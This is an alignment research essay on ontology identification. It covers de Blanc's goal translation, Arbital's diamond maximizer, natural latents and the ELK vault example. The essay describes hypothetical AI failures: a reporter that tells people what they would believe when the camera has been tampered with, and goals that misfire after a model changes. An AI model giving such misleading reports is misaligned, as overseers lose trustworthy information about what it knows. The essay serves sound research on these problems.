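An AI can keep its goal but replace the model of the world in which its programmers stated that goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model contains. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model. If every sufficiently accurate model had to contain the same latent variables, a goal stated in terms of those variables would still refer to something after a switch from one such model to another.

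### Goals stated in an outdated model

De Blanc proposes translating the goal. In his setting, the old and new models each have a finite number of hidden states, take the agent's actions as input, and produce its sensor readings as output. His method searches for a map φ from new states to old ones, and another map in the opposite direction, that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. The maps can be probabilistic, and the method does not use the names of the states. If *U* gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of *U* over the old states that φ assigns to it.

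He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then discovers a fifth. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map he found in ten runs sends each end to the matching end, and sends the new middle cell to each of the two old inner cells with probability about one half. The goal of standing at the right end therefore carries over intact. A goal of standing in the second cell from the left would change, because that cell would still be worth 1 but the middle cell would now be worth about 0.5.

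Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose diamond as a test case because it has a precise physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes two ways in which even the goal of maximizing diamond can fail. The programmers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or they may not know how the agent's model represents them.

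The article imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. When this agent sees evidence of nuclear physics, the simplest such universe that fits the evidence contains a giant computer that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamond in the world outside the simulation. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a similar failure in a system that learns its goal from labelled outcomes. If the system's new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic "carbon atom", it may find no diamond anywhere and become indifferent between almost all outcomes.

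It is even harder to know how an AI's model of the world represents diamond when the AI learns the model than when people write it by hand. A critic in the comments on the Arbital article calls the problem an artefact of the toy example, since nobody expects to write such a model by hand. That is a fair objection to the story about indivisible atoms, but learned models still have the problem.

### Pointing at latent variables

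*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) traces the difficulty to latent variables. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. Human values are therefore functions of latent variables in human models, and an AI meant to serve those values must find out which variables in its own model, if any, correspond to the human ones. Some human variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, correspond to nothing, even though a person may care about them.

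Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turn this into a training problem. They imagine a vault that holds a diamond. One network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. A second network, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts them into human terms. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but different answers when a thief has tampered with the camera well enough to fool people.

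### The argument from uniqueness

Quine claimed that theories can agree on every observation and still posit different things, and he meant theories that differ in more than wording. Swapping "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook changes only the wording, because the new sentences contradict the original but swapping the words back removes the conflict. Identifiability theorems also treat models that differ only by renaming as the same. Within a restricted model class, they rule out models that agree on every observation but differ in what they posit. Quine was talking about all theories, so the theorems don't refute him, and their value here depends on whether the restriction is reasonable.

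Applied to an AI, the argument has five premises:

1. The process behind the observations belongs to a model class in which the observed distribution determines the hierarchy.
2. The AI has learned the observed distribution accurately enough.
3. The AI's internal variables implement that hierarchy.
4. The human concept is one of the variables in the hierarchy.
5. The remaining ambiguities, such as the names of the states, do no harm.

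If all five premises are true, the concept has exactly one counterpart in the AI's model and in any later model to which the premises also apply.

A simplified vault shows what each premise involves. Suppose a pedestal holds a diamond in 90% of checks and is empty in the rest. A camera, a scale and a heat probe each report whether the diamond is there, with 95% accuracy and independent errors. By Chang's theorem, the joint distribution of their reports determines a hidden variable whose two states have probabilities 90% and 10%, along with each sensor's error rates.

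### Is the world regular enough?

Uniqueness theorems cover many kinds of hierarchy besides trees, and many of their conditions fail only on sets of measure zero. Some physical systems, such as a gas at equilibrium, have approximate natural latents. These are good reasons to expect identifiable structure in at least part of the world.

We often can't tell from the observed distribution whether the assumed model class is right. Suppose the camera and the scale in the vault share a cable that fails in 2% of checks, and both report an empty pedestal when it does. The two-state model still fits the three sensors' readings exactly. But its "empty" state now covers 12% of checks instead of 10%, and the heat probe appears to report a diamond in 20% of those instead of 5%. The recovered variable is now roughly "the pedestal is empty or the cable has failed". A fourth sensor with its own cable would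 reveal the mistake, because the quartet test would then group the camera and the scale under their own hidden parent, but in a model of the whole world nobody knows which extra sensor to add.

Arbital suggests instead restricting the AI to models written in a language of objects, causes and categories. The language would be rich enough to describe any environment, and the hope is that the simplest accurate description would contain a category for diamond that programmers could find. But if the language suits the environment badly, the best description may again be a simulation of some other program, with the diamond hidden inside.

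### Has the AI learned the right distribution?

An AI can train on far more observations than any person sees in a lifetime, and the approximate versions of the theorems tolerate small errors. But training mostly rewards accuracy on common cases, and ontology identification matters most in rare ones. If a thief leaves a replica on the pedestal once in 100,000 checks, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 checks include no replica. A model trained on those checks could be almost perfectly accurate on average without a state for "replica".

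The premise also assumes that people and the AI have the same observations, but an AI may receive readings from thousands of instruments, and people have senses and memories that it lacks. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their theorem allows two models to disagree about other observables, as long as they agree on the distribution of the ones that the latents explain. A natural latent over those shared observables still translates.

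That helps with concepts that show up in the shared observations, but not with what only one side can see. Suppose the replica fools all three sensors in the vault, but the AI also has an ultraviolet sensor that can detect it. The shared readings support only two states, "diamond-like object" and "empty". The AI's model has a third state, for the replica. The owner would want to know about this state but can't tell from the shared readings that it exists.

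### Do the AI's variables match the hierarchy?

The best argument that they do is that accurate prediction requires much of the same information. Let *q* be the probability that the diamond is there, given the readings of the camera and the scale. The heat probe then reports a diamond with probability

$$0.95q + 0.05(1-q) = 0.05 + 0.9q.$$

The probability that the probe reports a diamond is 95% if both other sensors report one, 86% if one does and 7% if neither does. Anyone who knows the error rates can work backwards from these predictions to *q*, the probability that the diamond is there, which is above 99.9% in the first case, 90% in the second and 2.4% in the third. They can therefore get the right *q* from any network that predicts the probe correctly, however it does the calculation.

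But the same predictions can come from a table with one entry for each of the four combinations of camera and scale readings, and no part of that table represents the diamond. A table would be too large for realistic data, so a network needs something more compact, but compactness doesn't guarantee that the network's variables match the hierarchy one to one. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network often find different features, which at least shows that the variables are hard to identify.

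A more capable model might also work at a finer level than people do. A comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) imagines an AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. Its simulations contain people who have concepts, but the AI doesn't use those concepts in its reasoning. Someone instructing this AI would need to specify the instruction in terms of quantum fields.

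One reply is that this would take an absurd amount of computation. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would keep several levels of description, thinking about wings when it does aerodynamics and about atoms when it does chemistry. Another reply is that the translatability theorem applies however detailed the AI's model is, as long as the human concept is a natural latent. In a simple case from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, so one can find out whether the diamond is in the vault by checking the points inside the vault.

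Even if such a translation exists, it may be too long to find. Christiano and colleagues note that each extra layer between the AI's level and the human level could make the translation more complicated. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may not even look like abstractions to a person. *Ontology Identification Problem in Computational Agents*, a 2016 University of Tartu thesis, likewise treats differences in granularity as only one of several categories, each needing its own methods.

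### Are human concepts among the variables?

Some human concepts are surely ones an AI would also learn. Wentworth uses the example of trees. An observer can learn a lot about other trees by looking at one, and even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this. Concepts that help people predict things should also help an AI predict them.

Yudkowsky accepts this only in part. In his reply to Wentworth's post, he writes that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. But he expects much larger differences for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, "easy to understand" depends on what a human brain finds easy. He considers human values heavily reflective too. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about AI concepts being alien where it matters.

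Many everyday concepts depend on human purposes. Comments on *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) mention "chair", which covers stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats because one person can sit on each of them, and "honesty", which seems to include a judgment that the behaviour is good. The article criticizes work on natural latents for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely dealing with concepts like friendship or loyalty.

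The natural response is that people are part of the world too, so an AI that predicts what people buy, say and sit on has a use for variables that describe their purposes. Another commenter on Wentworth's post makes this argument about values. Wentworth, replying to Yudkowsky a year and a half later, thought that an AI might need the human version of such a concept to model people, but would use it very differently from how people do. This could be enough for ontology identification, which aims to find the concept in the AI's model and doesn't require the AI to think with it.

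This response works less well when people haven't settled what their concept covers. An example on Arbital is whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon for someone who wants diamonds. Arbital compares this to whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters morally. Even if the facts about chimpanzee brains were completely clear, the question would remain. An AI might predict how people will answer, but no hidden variable in the data makes one answer correct.

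Suppose the owner of the diamond in the vault inherited it from her grandmother, and a thief replaces it with a synthetic diamond that no available test can distinguish from the original. The variable "a diamond is on the pedestal" is identifiable, and its value hasn't changed, but the owner cares about a different variable, which depends on the stone's history. An AI with records of the theft could have such a variable, but it couldn't learn one from measurements of the stones.

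### Are the remaining ambiguities harmless?

It makes no difference which hidden state has which name if someone only wants to predict the heat probe, but it matters a great deal for goals. The theorem recovers the vault's two states without identifying which one is "diamond", so an AI meant to keep the diamond on the pedestal could choose the wrong state and would then keep the pedestal empty.

Other ambiguities are less obvious. The theorems for nonlinear models recover a quantity only up to a one-to-one map, so an AI might represent the amount of diamond by its cube. More diamond still means a higher number, but averaging the cubes can change which option ranks highest. Suppose the AI can either make 2 kilograms for certain or take an even chance of 3 kilograms or nothing. The certain option is better, because it yields 2 kilograms and the gamble averages 1.5. But the average cube is 8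 for the certain option and 13.5 for the gamble, so an AI that maximises the average of its own variable will gamble.

Shared observations and actions can supply much of what the theorems leave undetermined. In the corridor example, de Blanc's method ignores the names of the cells and still matches right end to right end, because both models use the same actions and sensor readings. If the two ends looked alike and nobody knew which action was "left", the mirror image would fit just as well. Where such symmetries remain, people have to supply the information needed to choose between the matches.

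### What labelled examples add

If the first four premises are true, finding the right variable takes few labels. Suppose the AI's model has a million two-state variables. Either state of each variable could mean "diamond present", so there are two million candidates. If a wrong candidate agrees with each label only half the time, 28 correct labels eliminate all the wrong ones with more than 99% probability. Wentworth and Lorell mention that small children learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that the children have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word.

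Without uniqueness, identifying a concept requires many more labels. If the concept can be any function of just ten two-state variables, each of the 1,024 combinations of values needs its own label, because the label for one combination gives no information about the others. A continuous quantity needs labels along its whole range to rule out distortions such as cubing.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the puzzle of where information about human values would come from if a small set of answers to objective questions were enough to identify concepts that depend on those values. In the argument from uniqueness, most of it would have to come from unlabelled data and the assumptions about the model class, and the labels would only select among variables already in the model. So a few labels can't identify a concept that the unlabelled data and the assumptions leave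 undetermined.

Labels also can't separate two variables that agree on every labelled example. Soares retells a parable about a classifier trained to spot tanks hidden in photographs of woods. All the pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the rest on a sunny one, so the classifier learned to recognise brightness. He suggests that a system should notice such ambiguities and ask about them, but he worries that it might spend weeks asking about wind and elevation before it asks whether a happy-looking figure needs a brain to count as happy.

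An AI that models people well probably has one variable for whether a diamond is there and another for whether people believe it is. Both could be perfectly identifiable, but uniqueness would not help in choosing between them. If the labellers can't recognise replicas, and 5 of 500 labelled cases contain one, the belief variable matches all 500 labels and the diamond variable only 495. If the labellers use only cases where they can't be fooled, both variables match every label.

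Christiano and colleagues therefore look for training penalties that would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. A penalty on complexity can favour the simulator if the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning, but that model has a fixed size, whereas the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Requiring the reporter to read a single identified variable would block this, but it would still leave the choice between "diamond" and "believed diamond".

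### What interventions add

Interventions can distinguish models that fit passive observations equally well. If someone disconnects the shared cable in the vault while the diamond is in place, the camera and the scale show an empty pedestal, but the heat probe usually doesn't. This distinguishes "empty" from "cable failed" without a fourth sensor. Covering the camera doesn't change the scale's reading, so the image doesn't cause that reading, and passive data often can't show the direction of causation.

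People who intervene also know what they did, which makes them better labellers. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator labels the result correctly, but a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong.

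A reporter that simulates a more careful person who checks all hundred flaws still passes this test. The reporter fails only when the AI exploits something that no person understands, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors, and the operator can't create training examples of that. AI assistants might help the operator understand more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the operator's understanding may never catch up with the AI's, since training a network can be a more efficient way to gain predictive knowledge than doing science that people can follow.

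Researchers can also intervene on the AI's internal variables and see which predictions change. In the vault example, switching the variable that actually represents the diamond from "present" to "absent" should change the predicted readings of all three sensors. Switching the variable for what people believe should change the AI's prediction about whether someone will call the police, but not its prediction of the scale's reading. This test doesn't require labeled cases in which people were fooled.

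It does need some prediction on which the two variables differ. If a replica fools every sensor in the vault, that prediction might be about what a jeweller would find next week. If none of the AI's predictions depends on whether the stone is real, the AI doesn't need a variable for the difference to predict accurately, and there may be nothing for the intervention to find.
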